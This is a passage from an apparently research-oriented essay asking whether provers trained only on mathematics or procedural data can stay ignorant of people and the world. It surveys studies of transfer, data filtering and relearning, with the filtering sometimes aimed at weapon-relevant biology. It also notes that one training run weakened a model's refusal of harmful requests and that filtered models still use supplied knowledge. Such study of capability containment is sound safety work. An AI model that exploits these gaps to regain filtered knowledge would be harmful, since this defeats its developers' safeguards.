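Procedural data provide such sequences. A network can learn to predict correctly nested brackets, such as ( [ { } ] ), to copy a list without its duplicates or to put a list in order. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on meaningless sequences like these and then taught them multiplication. The best of these networks multiplied better than one first trained on OpenWebText, a collection of English web pages. The zero experiment would have been more informative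 if one of its networks had first been trained on procedural data.

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a wider range of tasks. In one, a memory task, the input listed 30 pairs of symbols and then repeated the first symbol of one pair, and the network had to supply the second. Networks that started from random weights reached about 10% accuracy, while networks first trained on nested brackets reached 98%. The skill probably carried over because predicting a closing bracket requires looking back for the opening bracket that matches it. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the symbols within each training sequence, so it depended on the structure of the data.

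The wrong practice could reduce accuracy on a later task. Practice at removing duplicates from lists raised later accuracy at sorting from 83% to 94%, but lowered it at one form of addition from 76% to 45%.

The team then briefly trained larger networks on procedural data before ordinary pretraining on web text, computer code or mathematics problems. Adding as little as 0.1% to 0.3% more data in this way improved the results in all three. The networks also needed less of the ordinary data to reach the same average prediction penalty.

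| Main training data | Procedural tokens used | Share of the main data still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 2.1 million | 55% |
| Code with comments | 2.1 million | 67% |
| Mathematics problems | 10.4 million | 86% |

Mathematics gained least, which is surprising because sorting and matching brackets look more like mathematics than like English. Perhaps mathematics problems already provide most of the same practice. The benefits for code went beyond prediction. A small code model with the procedural start solved some programming problems in a test where the same model without it solved none in up to 80 attempts.

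### Two follow-ups

A short first stage of training might make no difference by the end, so Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, trained a network for much longer. The network first learned to predict the next step in logical derivations that a program had generated from 247 rules, then trained on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. On 17 language tasks, including word formation and reading comprehension, it reached 80% accuracy after 36 billion fewer tokens of text than a network without the logic training. Its final average was 87.4%, compared with 77.3% for the other network.

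A third network was first trained to sort lists, merge them and remove duplicates, as in the earlier experiments. It finished at 76.8%, slightly below the network that started from random weights, so the advantage of that kind of data had disappeared by the end, at least on these tasks. The logic result also needs replication, because Cheng and colleagues trained each network only once, with 254 million weights. They also counted only tasks on which at least one of the networks first trained on symbolic data had reached 80%, which somewhat favours those networks.

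In September 2026, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues looked for the particular skill that abstract data improve (*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*). Their networks spent about the first 1% of training learning to keep track of a stack, a memory in which the last item added is the first to be removed. If a program adds A, adds B, removes an item and adds C, the stack contains A and C. After ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning, these networks scored up to 3.9 points higher out of 100 on questions that need several steps than networks that had skipped the stack training, although they were no better at predicting text.

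The improvement was mostly on questions where each step depends on the one before, such as finding the birthplace of a film's director. There was no consistent gain on questions that compare two independent facts. Networks that practised on queues, where the first item added is the first to come out, did no better than those with no practice. Stack practice in the middle of language training helped less than practice at the start, and practice afterwards did not help.

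### How far reasoning separates from knowledge

Procedural data contain no facts about people or objects. If training on them makes a network better at following a chain of steps, some of that skill does not come from knowledge of the world. A developer could then teach that part of the skill to a prover without teaching the prover anything about its users.

But learning to match brackets does not teach a network algebra, and in these experiments a network given this abstract practice still needed most of the ordinary mathematics data to perform as well as one without it. The practice also improved only certain skills, and the largest network had only 1.3 billion weights.

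Even inside the network, the separation is incomplete. Most of the benefit for pure code was in the attention layers, which bring in information from earlier in the sequence. The benefit for English was mostly in the layers that process each position separately, which many researchers believe store facts. Jiang and colleagues do not yet know how data without facts could improve those layers.

The two can also come apart in a fully trained model. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to remove what a model had memorized and keep its more general abilities. They worked at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Their method relies on how much the model's performance suffers when its weights change. If the trained weights w move a small distance t in the direction u, the prediction penalty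 L changes by roughly

L(w + tu) − L(w) ≈ ½ c t²,

where c is the curvature in that direction. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for a single memorized passage and 0 for 999 others, while a second direction has a curvature of 1 for all 1,000. On average, the first has a curvature of 0.1 and the second a curvature of 1. Removing the parts of the weights with low average curvature should therefore remove memorized passages and leave widely used abilities mostly intact.

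Merullo and colleagues did this to three layers of OLMo-2, a public language model with seven billion weights. The table gives the edited model's scores as a share of the original model's, across several tests of each ability.

| Ability | Share of the original score |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Finding facts in a supplied text | 93–99% |
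| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The edited model did almost as well as the original on logic, but its performance fell even more on mathematics than on factual recall. In one word problem about sheep in three cities, it wrote out the same correct steps as the original and reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. The model may have memorized many sums, or it may calculate with weights that do little else; the study doesn't establish which.

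This is good evidence that a model can reason with weights that are partly separate from those it uses for arithmetic and rarer facts. Losing arithmetic would matter less for a prover, which can use ordinary software to calculate. But the edited model still knew a great deal about the world. It could name a country's largest city nearly as well as before, although its accuracy at naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%. Knowledge that a model can lose after training may also have helped it learn. To find out whether a prover needs general text, researchers have to vary its training data.

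### AlphaGeometry 2 from three starting points

Google DeepMind made a comparison of this kind while building AlphaGeometry 2. It keeps the first version's pairing of a network with a deduction engine. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, trained networks in three ways, with about 300 million generated theorems as the main data:

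1. Some networks started from random weights.
2. One started as a version of Gemini, Google's general model, that had already trained on public mathematics data.
3. Others started from random weights but also received a picture of each figure.

The pretrained network, which had 3.3 billion weights, at first predicted the geometry data better than a network of similar size trained from random weights. After 200 billion tokens, the two were equally good. They also solved about the same number of olympiad problems. Translating the training data from symbols into English made no difference either.

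Pictures did not help that network solve more problems when the team used it alone. This could mean that geometry does not depend on seeing figures, but there are other possible explanations. Olympiad diagrams are crowded, the network receives them cut into patches, and models of this kind are poor at seeing fine detail. The text and the deduction engine also supply much of the information in the diagrams. Chervonyi and colleagues point out that many human contestants can solve hard geometry problems by calculation, without relying on the diagram.

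Combining networks with different starting points did help. The networks suggested somewhat different geometric points, so a system in which they shared the facts they had proved solved more problems than any one network alone. The full system solved 42 of 50 problems, compared with 16 for the deduction engine alone.

The result is evidence that earlier training on mathematical text adds little when a program can generate hundreds of millions of examples. It is weaker evidence about world knowledge, because the pretrained network had specialised in mathematics. Geometry is also an unusually easy test. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* describes a program with no neural network that solved the olympiad geometry problems of 2024 and 2025 in under 20 seconds each, so better training may have little left to improve.

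Starting with general language training seems to be much more valuable when examples are scarce. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes InternGeometry, an agent built on a language model that solved 44 of the same 50 problems after training on only 13,000 geometry examples, 0.004% of the number used for AlphaGeometry 2. The two systems search in different ways, so pretraining may not explain all of the reduction in examples. Still, the zero experiment fits the same pattern, since language training reduced the number of examples a network needed but did not remove the need for them. If this holds more widely, a developer could often make up for missing general text by generating more mathematics. That would be hardest in fields where nobody knows how to generate good examples.

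### What AlphaProof learned from

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind built for mathematics outside geometry, had much less general text in its own training than a general language model. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how its network of three billion weights learned:

1. It learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text.
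2. It imitated about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean.
3. It practised by reinforcement learning on about 80 million Lean statements, trying to prove or disprove each one.

General knowledge came in mainly through the third stage. Because problems written in Lean are scarce, a separate model based on Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, in many versions. Its mistakes did little harm, because the prover can still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated statement. Translating required an understanding of the original problems, but proving the resulting statements did not.

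At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition, although it took days. This is the best evidence here that a prover can become strong without broad pretraining of its own. It does not show that a prover can become strong without any knowledge of the world, because code and mathematical text contain information about the world. To build such a prover, a developer would have to filter out that information, which might make the prover weaker.

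### Why the leading systems start from general models

The best argument for general training is the record of 2026. OpenAI credited a general-purpose model with disproving Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, and Claude, which helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, is also a general-purpose product. Defenders of narrow provers have to explain why specialised systems were among the strongest in 2024 but, as far as the companies have disclosed, the leading results two years later came from systems built on broad pretraining.

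One explanation is that general text contains a great deal of mathematics. Besides papers and textbooks, it includes lecture notes and online discussions in which people explain why an approach failed. AlphaProof's first stage used text of this kind, without the rest of the web. If the mathematics is what helps, a developer could keep it and discard most of the other text, although separating the two would be laborious.

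General models can also translate problems from ordinary language into the formal language a prover uses. Gemini could translate 33 of 44 olympiad geometry problems into AlphaGeometry 2's language, and Chervonyi and colleagues say such translation takes considerable background knowledge and problem-solving skill. The prover can still be a separate, narrow system, as it was in AlphaProof's training, but the combined system then includes general knowledge of the world.

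World knowledge might also help with the mathematics itself. Grigori Perelman proved the original Poincaré conjecture with a process called Ricci flow, which smooths out a curved space much as heat spreads evenly through a piece of metal. Someone who knows how heat behaves may find it easier to guess what the flow will do. But mathematicians have had an equation for the spread of heat for two centuries. The training data of a model trained only on mathematics would include that equation and many theorems about it, so the model might not need to know about physical heat.

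Finally, companies may start from general models simply because they already have them. They have spent far more on those models than anyone has spent on a narrow one, so the results to date from the two kinds of model reflect unequal efforts. None of the experiments so far isolates a contribution from world knowledge.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A suitable experiment would train several models from scratch with the same design, the same computing power and the same large body of mathematical text. Each would receive an equal amount of additional training data, but of a different kind:

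- more mathematics
- procedural data
- ordinary English about an invented world, in which the objects and places are different and most facts about ours are false
- ordinary English about the real world, with the mathematics removed

Every model would then practise proofs in Lean with the same amount of search. The researchers would test the models on new theorems written in Lean, which they could read without English, and on the same theorems written in English. They would also test each model's knowledge of everyday facts, to check that the models differed in world knowledge.

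| What makes general text useful | Expected result for the model with real-world text |
|---|---|
| The mathematics it contains | No better than the model with more mathematics |
| Practice at reading | Better than the models without English, but only on problems in words |
| Practice with structured sequences | No better than the model with procedural data |
| World knowledge | Better than all the others on theorems written in Lean |

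Parts of this experiment already exist. *Limite 1B*, a mathematics model from November 2026, resembles the first of these models. Its developers pretrained it on 236 billion tokens and tried to include only mathematics (*Limite 1B*, 2026). Much of the material is synthetic, including textbooks and conversations between teachers and students. The conversations also contain information about people, and if general language models wrote the material, some of their knowledge may have passed into it.

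*What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) also compared models with different training data, on a much larger scale. It trained some models from scratch on 10 trillion tokens, and others on the same data without its code or without its mathematics. To measure what general language adds, a study would instead need to remove the general text and keep the mathematics.

The invented world would be the hardest part to get right. If it contained people who lie and keep secrets, a model could learn about deception without learning any true facts about Earth. Knowledge of people matters most for safety, and a second version of the world without any people would show whether that knowledge contributes anything to mathematics.

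The answer might also change with the size of the model. In a small network, facts about the world may take up room needed for mathematics, while a large network has room for both. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the experiment at several sizes and include problems well beyond olympiad level. They should also measure how much extra mathematical training a narrow model needs to catch up. A developer could pay for twice as many generated problems if that were enough, but more spending would not make up for the missing text if some theorems stayed out of reach however long the narrow model trained.

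## Whether a mathematically trained model stays narrow

A prover that is safe because it has no knowledge of people stays safe only while that remains true. Mathematical training could broaden the prover in two ways. It could build skills, such as planning, that also work on other subjects, or the mathematical text could contain facts that the developer meant to leave out. Researchers have studied the first possibility mainly by giving general language models extra training in mathematics and testing them on other subjects.

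### One model trained in two ways

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 public models on mathematics, on other tasks that need reasoning, and on tasks that need little, such as following instructions. It compared nine models trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions, with six trained by reinforcement learning. On the tasks that need little reasoning, all nine supervised models did worse on average than the models they started from, while five of the six reinforcement learning models did better.

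The audit is somewhat biased against imitation. Seven of the nine imitators started from models that already followed instructions well, so they had more of that ability to lose, whereas the other six models all started from base models, which have had only pretraining. Huan and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment, which is better evidence. They trained copies of one general model, Qwen3-14B-Base, which has 14 billion weights, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy imitated a larger Qwen model's solutions, excluding those with a wrong final answer. Another made 16 attempts at each problem and was rewarded for the correct ones.

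| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 (school mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
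| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented claims) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved every score in the table. Imitation raised the scores for science and planning but lowered those for coding and all four tasks that need little reasoning.

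### Working out the transferability index

To summarise such results, Huan and colleagues define a transferability index. The relative gain on a test is the change in score divided by the score before training. The index for a group of tests is

100 × (average relative gain in the group) / (average relative gain in mathematics).

An index of 100 means that the other abilities improved as much as mathematics, in proportion to where they started. A negative index means that they got worse. For the copy trained by reinforcement learning, the scores in the table give these averages:

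- mathematics: (3.28 + 3.09 + 0.45 + 0.21) / 4 = 1.76
- other reasoning: (0.35 + 0.37 + 5.11 + 0.07) / 4 = 1.48

The index for other reasoning is therefore about 84, close to the 79.6 that Huan and colleagues report. Nearly all of it comes from the planning test, which contributes 5.11 because its score before training was only 10.7. Without that test, the average gain is 0.26 and the index falls to 15. For the imitation copy, the index is about 86 with the planning test and slightly below zero without it.

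The base model's score of 10.7 is probably a poor measure of its ability to plan. The test is multiple choice with four options, so random guessing would score about 25. The base model must often have failed to answer in the format the scoring program expected. Mathematical training may have fixed this formatting problem without teaching the model any planning.

The index also rewards a model for improving little at mathematics, because a small gain makes the denominator small. A second imitation copy, which learned from shorter solutions, gained only 18% on average in mathematics and has an index of 741.5. The index is undefined when a starting score is zero. Llama-3.1-8B starts at zero on both AIME tests, yet Huan and colleagues report an index of 88.5 for a model trained from it. They also report the reinforcement-learning copy's average score for other reasoning as 60.0, but the four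 scores average 51.0.

An index of 15 may still be too low, because the two AIME tests also had low starting scores, which inflates the relative gain in mathematics. The copy gained an average of 26 points in mathematics and 9.5 points on the three other reasoning tests, about a third as much. Some transfer therefore seems real, but much less than the published index suggests.

### What imitation damages

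The fall in the HaluEval score from 35.7 to 2.3 is too large for a loss of knowledge to explain. HaluEval tests whether a model can tell if a text contains an invented claim, so guessing would get about half the answers right. A model that scores 2.3 is mostly failing to give a usable answer.

One of the paper's examples shows how this can happen. The prompt asked for a resignation email and told the model to begin by repeating the request word for word. The copy trained with reinforcement learning did so and then wrote a normal email. The copy trained by imitation broke the instructions by first reasoning aloud about them, and then repeated itself for more than 3,000 tokens. It had learned to deliberate at length from its training on mathematics, and now did this on other tasks too.

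Reinforcement learning probably does less damage than imitation because it trains a model on its own attempts, while imitation trains it to write like another model. Huan and colleagues compared each copy's predictions with the original's, using a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. On the instruction-following test, the distance was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after imitation of the shorter solutions.

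### A partial replication

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) repeated much of the experiment with the same base model and 48,000 problems from the same collection. Before training, the model scored 54.3 on the planning test, not 10.7. Reinforcement learning raised that score to 66.1, the science score from 42.4 to 47.3, and the coding score from 29.4 to 35.3. On the same four tests of other reasoning, these results give an index of about 20, or 16 without the planning test. This is close to the corrected figure of 15, although the mathematics tests were slightly different.

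The two studies' results differ on the harm done by reinforcement learning. In the replication, it lowered the model's score for instruction following from 66.2 to 59.6 and for using software tools from 30.9 to 22.7. The model also became worse at refusing harmful requests. Imitation again did more damage overall, but it raised the science score to 56.1, well above that of the copy trained with reinforcement learning.

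The results also depended on the starting model. After reinforcement learning on the same problems, Google's Gemma-3-12B got worse at science and planning and better at using tools, while Qwen had changed in the opposite direction on all three. Gemma gained only two points on MATH500, so it may have learned too little mathematics for much to transfer.

### Choosing among methods the model already has

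Training could improve coding without teaching anything new about code. Cheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mainly changes which method a model tries first. For each of 240 questions, they compared 16 answers the Qwen model gave before training with 16 it gave afterward. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one coding problem, all 16 earlier answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the later ones used the much faster binary search.

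They describe the effect with a simplified model. Let p(z) be the share of answers to a new problem that use method z before training, and let r(z) be the factor by which training changed that method's share on a practice problem. If c measures how similar the two problems are in the network's internal representation, the share after training is proportional to

p(z) × r(z)ᶜ.

Suppose practice on a mathematics problem raises method A from 20% of answers to 60% and cuts method B from 80% to 40%. Then r is 3 for A and ½ for B. On a coding problem where the model used A 10% of the time before the practice, it will now use A 40% of the time if c = 1, 21% if c = ½, and still 10% if c = 0. The increase helps if the coding problem needs A and hurts if it needs B, so the same mechanism can produce both transfer and forgetting.

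It is harder to tell whether training ever adds a new method. If training only made the model use some of its existing methods more often, the original model should solve nearly as many problems when it gets enough attempts. The results on AIME 2024 fit this prediction. With 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems, the original solved 27 and the trained model 25. But on a puzzle called BoxNet, the trained model solved 51% and the original 34%. This does not prove that the trained model learned a new method, because 1,024 attempts can miss a method that the original rarely uses. A method used once in 10,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of appearing in 1,024. If training makes it twenty times as common, the chance rises to 87%.

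Other evidence fits the idea that methods transfer. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of fine-tuning five models on worked solutions that shared either a topic or a method with the test problems. For test problems that use pigeonhole arguments about geometry, for example, a model could be trained on other geometry problems or on pigeonhole arguments about numbers. Sharing the method helped more than sharing the topic in all 40 comparisons.

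At least at first, a model can use only the methods it learned in earlier training. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) proposes beginning reasoning training with mathematics, and assumes that pretraining has already given the model the necessary skills in a weak form. Its method worked well on Qwen but produced only small gains on Llama, a model from Meta.

### Five kinds of mathematical training

*Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of training methods, again starting from models with general pretraining. Training models to imitate long solutions in which the writer checks and corrects the work had the clearest effect. LIMO, a model with 32 billion weights, was trained on only 817 such solutions, all mathematical. Its scores rose on all six general tests, from 26.4 to 44.5 on logic-grid puzzles, for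 example, and its answers on one logic test became more than five times as long.

A model can't learn logic, science and coding from 817 mathematics problems, so the training must have led it to use abilities it already had, by taking longer over each question. Length also mattered in a related comparison. A model trained on about 1,000 long solutions, most of them mathematical, improved on five of the six general tests. When the researchers trained it on shortened versions of the solutions instead, it got worse on five of the six.

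These gains are consistent with the damage that Huan and colleagues found. LIMO, one of the models they audited, also improved at other kinds of reasoning but got slightly worse at tasks that need little reasoning. Long deliberation helps with a logic puzzle but gets in the way when a task needs only a short answer.

The other methods had weaker or less consistent effects:

- Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved most of the general scores in three Qwen models.
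- Imitating short solutions lowered six of eight general scores in each of two models. (Zhou and colleagues write seven and eight, but their own table shows six and six.)
- Imitating answers to questions from across science and engineering raised four scores, lowered three and left one unchanged.
- Continued pretraining on mathematical text raised six of eight scores in one model and four of eight in another.

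Continued pretraining is the most relevant to a narrow prover because it is the closest to how such a prover would be trained. DeepSeekMath, a coding model trained further on mathematical text, gained about six points on two tests of school and college science. Some of that gain could come from knowledge rather than reasoning, since web pages about mathematics often discuss physics.

Everyday common sense declined instead. WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun or missing word refers to, as in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". Scores fell by 1 to 5.5 points in all five models that Zhou and colleagues trained or tested with short solutions, science questions or mathematical text. Mathematical training seems to displace a little of this knowledge, but a model that falls from 75.8 to 71.0, where guessing gives 50, still has most of it.

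### What these studies cannot show about a mathematics-only model

Every model in these studies had general pretraining before its mathematical training. When mathematical training improved a model's score on a healthcare exam, the model had already learned the medical facts. The studies therefore show how mathematical training brings out or damages what a general model has already learned. A prover trained from random weights on mathematics alone would have no medical facts to use, however good its reasoning became.

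A prover trained only on mathematics could still acquire methods that work outside it. Splitting a problem into cases, working backwards from a goal and checking each step are useful for almost anything, including plans that involve people. Such a prover would reason in a fairly general way despite knowing little beyond mathematics. It would be harmless as long as it lacked facts about the world, but it might use those facts well if someone supplied them.

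Researchers could cheaply test whether a mathematically trained model stays narrow. They could take a prover such as NanoProof, which started from random weights, and an untrained network of the same size, and give both the same few examples of planning problems whose rules are fully stated in symbols. If the prover learned to solve such problems much faster, that would show its mathematical training had produced a wider ability.

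### Filtering a subject out of the training data

Whether a model stays ignorant of a subject depends mostly on the text it is trained on. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models from learning biology that might help someone build a weapon. They listed technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject and flagged every training document that contained at least two of those terms. The stricter of their two filters discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In the last phase of training, the less strict filter used a small classifier to restore about half the flagged documents.

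The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. When the test did not show the possible answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance on the removed subject. They matched an unfiltered model on general tests. Multiple-choice results were less clear, partly because such tests are easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original version of this one.

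Removing a whole document because one sentence is about an unwanted subject also discards useful text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to leave the network's knowledge of biology intact. A classifier identified medical words and phrases, which the researchers either replaced with a blank marker or left for the network to read without training it to predict them.

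The largest model had 1.8 billion weights. With medical tokens blanked out during training, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were filtered out instead, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams, did slightly worse in biology and did not do measurably worse in other subjects. Asked about bone cysts, it answered that they "are a type of bacteria". The effect of filtering grew with model size, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to filter a much larger model.

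### How easily a filtered model relearns

If a model learns a subject and is then trained to suppress it, a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can usually restore it. Restoring the subject is much harder when it was filtered out of the model's original training data. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens about the removed subject, and the models were still resistant to learning it. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, relearning medicine took 13 times as many tokens after filtering as after a leading suppression method.

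Suppression works better during pretraining than after it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also interrupted pretraining with steps that made the network worse at predicting such text. A network with a billion weights trained this way needed over 20 times as many medical tokens to catch up with an unfiltered network as one trained with filtering alone.

These experiments assume an outsider who has the weights and wants to restore the missing subject. For an isolated prover, the greater danger is that its users or developers will supply the knowledge by accident, and filtering gives little protection against that. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions about the removed subject well when the prompt included a passage with the answer, because filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to use them. A prover that reads only formal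 statements is safer in this respect than one with a search tool or a chat window.

A filtered model may still distinguish the kind of content that was removed from its training data. Rathi and Radford tested whether a simple classifier could separate medical words from others using their models' internal activity. It did almost as well with the filtered models as with the unfiltered one, and the gap shrank as the models grew. They suggest that the networks had learned to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. Similarly, a prover might distinguish symbols in its data that do not behave like mathematics, without representing what they refer to.

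Filtering also seems to be more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower harmful behaviours (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model needs precise facts from a small number of documents to answer a technical question, but can be rude or compliant without any particular fact. Deception falls between the two, because lying to a particular person takes facts about that person, while the general idea of gaining by misleading someone appears in a huge range of texts.

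### How much a filter can miss

No filter catches all unwanted text. Rathi and Radford's best token classifier disagreed with their reference labels 11% of the time, and small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold catches more unwanted text but also removes more useful text, and their stricter filters made the models worse at everything.

A model can learn from small amounts of off-topic text left in its training data. GPT-2 was trained on English pages, but a few quoted a French sentence or two, and the model learned some basic French. To use invented figures, suppose a developer assembles 300 billion tokens of mathematics and 0.1% of it is about people. That is 300 million tokens about people, or roughly 3,000 books.

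Larger models learn more from each example, so they might also learn more from the unwanted text that filtering misses. Rathi and Radford saw no sign of this in models of up to 1.8 billion weights but warn that the trend could reverse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists it as an open question, along with whether a model could develop an unsafe ability from entirely harmless text.

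It is also easy to overestimate a filter's effect. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter. The developer of a narrow prover would likewise need to train an otherwise identical model on unfiltered data to measure the filter's effect.

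### What mathematical text reveals

These filters remove one subject from a general collection, whereas a narrow prover needs a collection that contains only one subject. This is simpler in one way, because nobody has to list the dangerous topics. But the text that remains must not cover other subjects, and mathematics as people write it includes a great deal about them. Zhou and colleagues compared the topics in OpenWebMath, a large collection of mathematical web pages, with the topics of general reasoning tests and found considerable overlap. A set of problems written to train mathematics models overlapped much less.

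How much a prover could learn about the world depends on which kind of mathematical text it reads.

| Training data | About people | About computers |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages on mathematics | Questions, mistakes, arguments, exams and jobs | Programs, error messages and hardware |
| School word problems | Prices, ages, journeys and families | Very little |
| Research papers | Names, institutions, rivalries and applications | Algorithms and their running times |
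| Lean libraries written by people | Authors' names, comments and choice of theorems | Limits on how long a proof check may run |
| Proofs generated from axioms | The choice of axioms and notation | Almost nothing |

Discussion pages are among the most useful of these for learning mathematics, but probably the worst for safety. When a student writes that the answer should be 12 and somebody explains which step went wrong, the exchange shows a false belief, what caused it and how to change it. To predict many thousands of such exchanges well, a network has to represent what the students believe.

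Some of the sensitive content is mathematics itself. Take a simple betting game in which two players each put one coin in the pot and the first draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low. Only she sees it. She can give up the pot or bet another coin, and the second player can then fold or match the bet. A high card wins if he matches, and a low card loses. She should always bet with a high card. If she also bets with a low card a fraction p of the time, a bet is a bluff with probability p/(1 + p). By matching, he wins three coins against a bluff and loses one otherwise, so he has nothing to gain either way when

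3p = 1, or p = 1/3.

Her best strategy is therefore to bluff with a third of her low cards. This earns her a third of a coin per game on average, while never bluffing would earn her nothing against a player who always folds to a bet. This is a theorem about deception that contains no facts about human beings. Learning it would not give a prover any reason to infer that it had an opponent. But a developer who wanted a prover with no concept of misleading anyone would have to leave out game theory and probably much of cryptography, as well as the discussion pages.

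The human-written source with the least general knowledge of the world is a library of formal proofs, with the comments and authors' names removed and the theorem names replaced by arbitrary codes. Most of what remains is logic. But such libraries are small, so the developer would have to add generated proofs. The developer would also lose all the informal explanation.

A developer could check whether the finished prover stayed narrow by measuring how quickly it learns about people. The developer would fine-tune a copy on ordinary stories, count the tokens it needs to reach a set level of performance, and do the same with a network trained only on procedural data. If the prover needed far fewer tokens, it had probably learned something about people from its mathematical training.

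## Whether science needs more knowledge of the world than mathematics does

In principle, a system can prove theorems from axioms alone. A scientific claim must also agree with observations, which nobody can derive from axioms. Even a system that does only one science therefore needs some information about the physical world, though perhaps far less than a person has.

Observations alone do not settle which theory is right. Suppose a law f(x) exactly fits measurements at x₁, x₂ and x₃. So does

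f(x) + c(x − x₁)(x − x₂)(x − x₃)

for any number c, because the added term is zero at all three points. A fourth measurement would rule out these rivals, but a slightly longer term would produce new ones. Scientists get round this by preferring simple theories and by making new measurements where the rivals disagree. Scientist AI, which runs no experiments, would have to rely on its preference for short theories.

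A scientific system can draw on specialist data (measurements from its field, such as the positions of planets), general knowledge of the world, and experiments, which provide new measurements. A developer who wants the system to know nothing about people must supply the specialist data and perhaps a way to run experiments, but may be able to leave out most general knowledge.

### Predicting the shapes of proteins

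Protein-structure prediction is the best evidence that scientific ability can be built without a body or general knowledge of the world. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and measuring the shape can take months of laboratory work. In 2020, Google DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in a competition to predict structures that experimenters had measured but not yet published. Its typical error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next-best program.

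AlphaFold 2 compares a protein with related proteins in other organisms. Suppose a positive charge at one position attracts a negative charge at another and holds two parts of the chain together. If a mutation reverses one charge, a second mutation that reverses the other can restore the attraction. Positions that touch therefore tend to change together during evolution, and AlphaFold 2 uses these paired changes as evidence of which parts of the chain are close.

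The network learned this without any general text. But it was much less accurate for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives, so it had not simply learned the physics of folding. It could do without a laboratory only because experimenters had already spent some 50 years measuring the structures it learned from.

### Recovering laws of motion

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, preferring short formulas. *AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses this method and also invents its own physical concepts. In each of up to 1,200 trials, the system picks an experiment and a few concepts and looks for a relation between them. If a law that held in other experiments fails in this one, the system tries to repair it by adding a simple term. For example, it found that the energy of motion stays constant when balls collide elastically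 but not when a spring is involved, and added a term for the energy stored in the spring.

On average the system found about 90 concepts and 50 general laws, including Newton's second law and the conservation of energy. It defined a ball's mass in two ways, by how far the ball stretched a spring and by how fast it bounced on one. Physicists call these gravitational and inertial mass. The system found that the two always agree and kept only one definition. Einstein treated the same agreement as a clue to a new theory of gravity, so a search for short formulas can discard something important.

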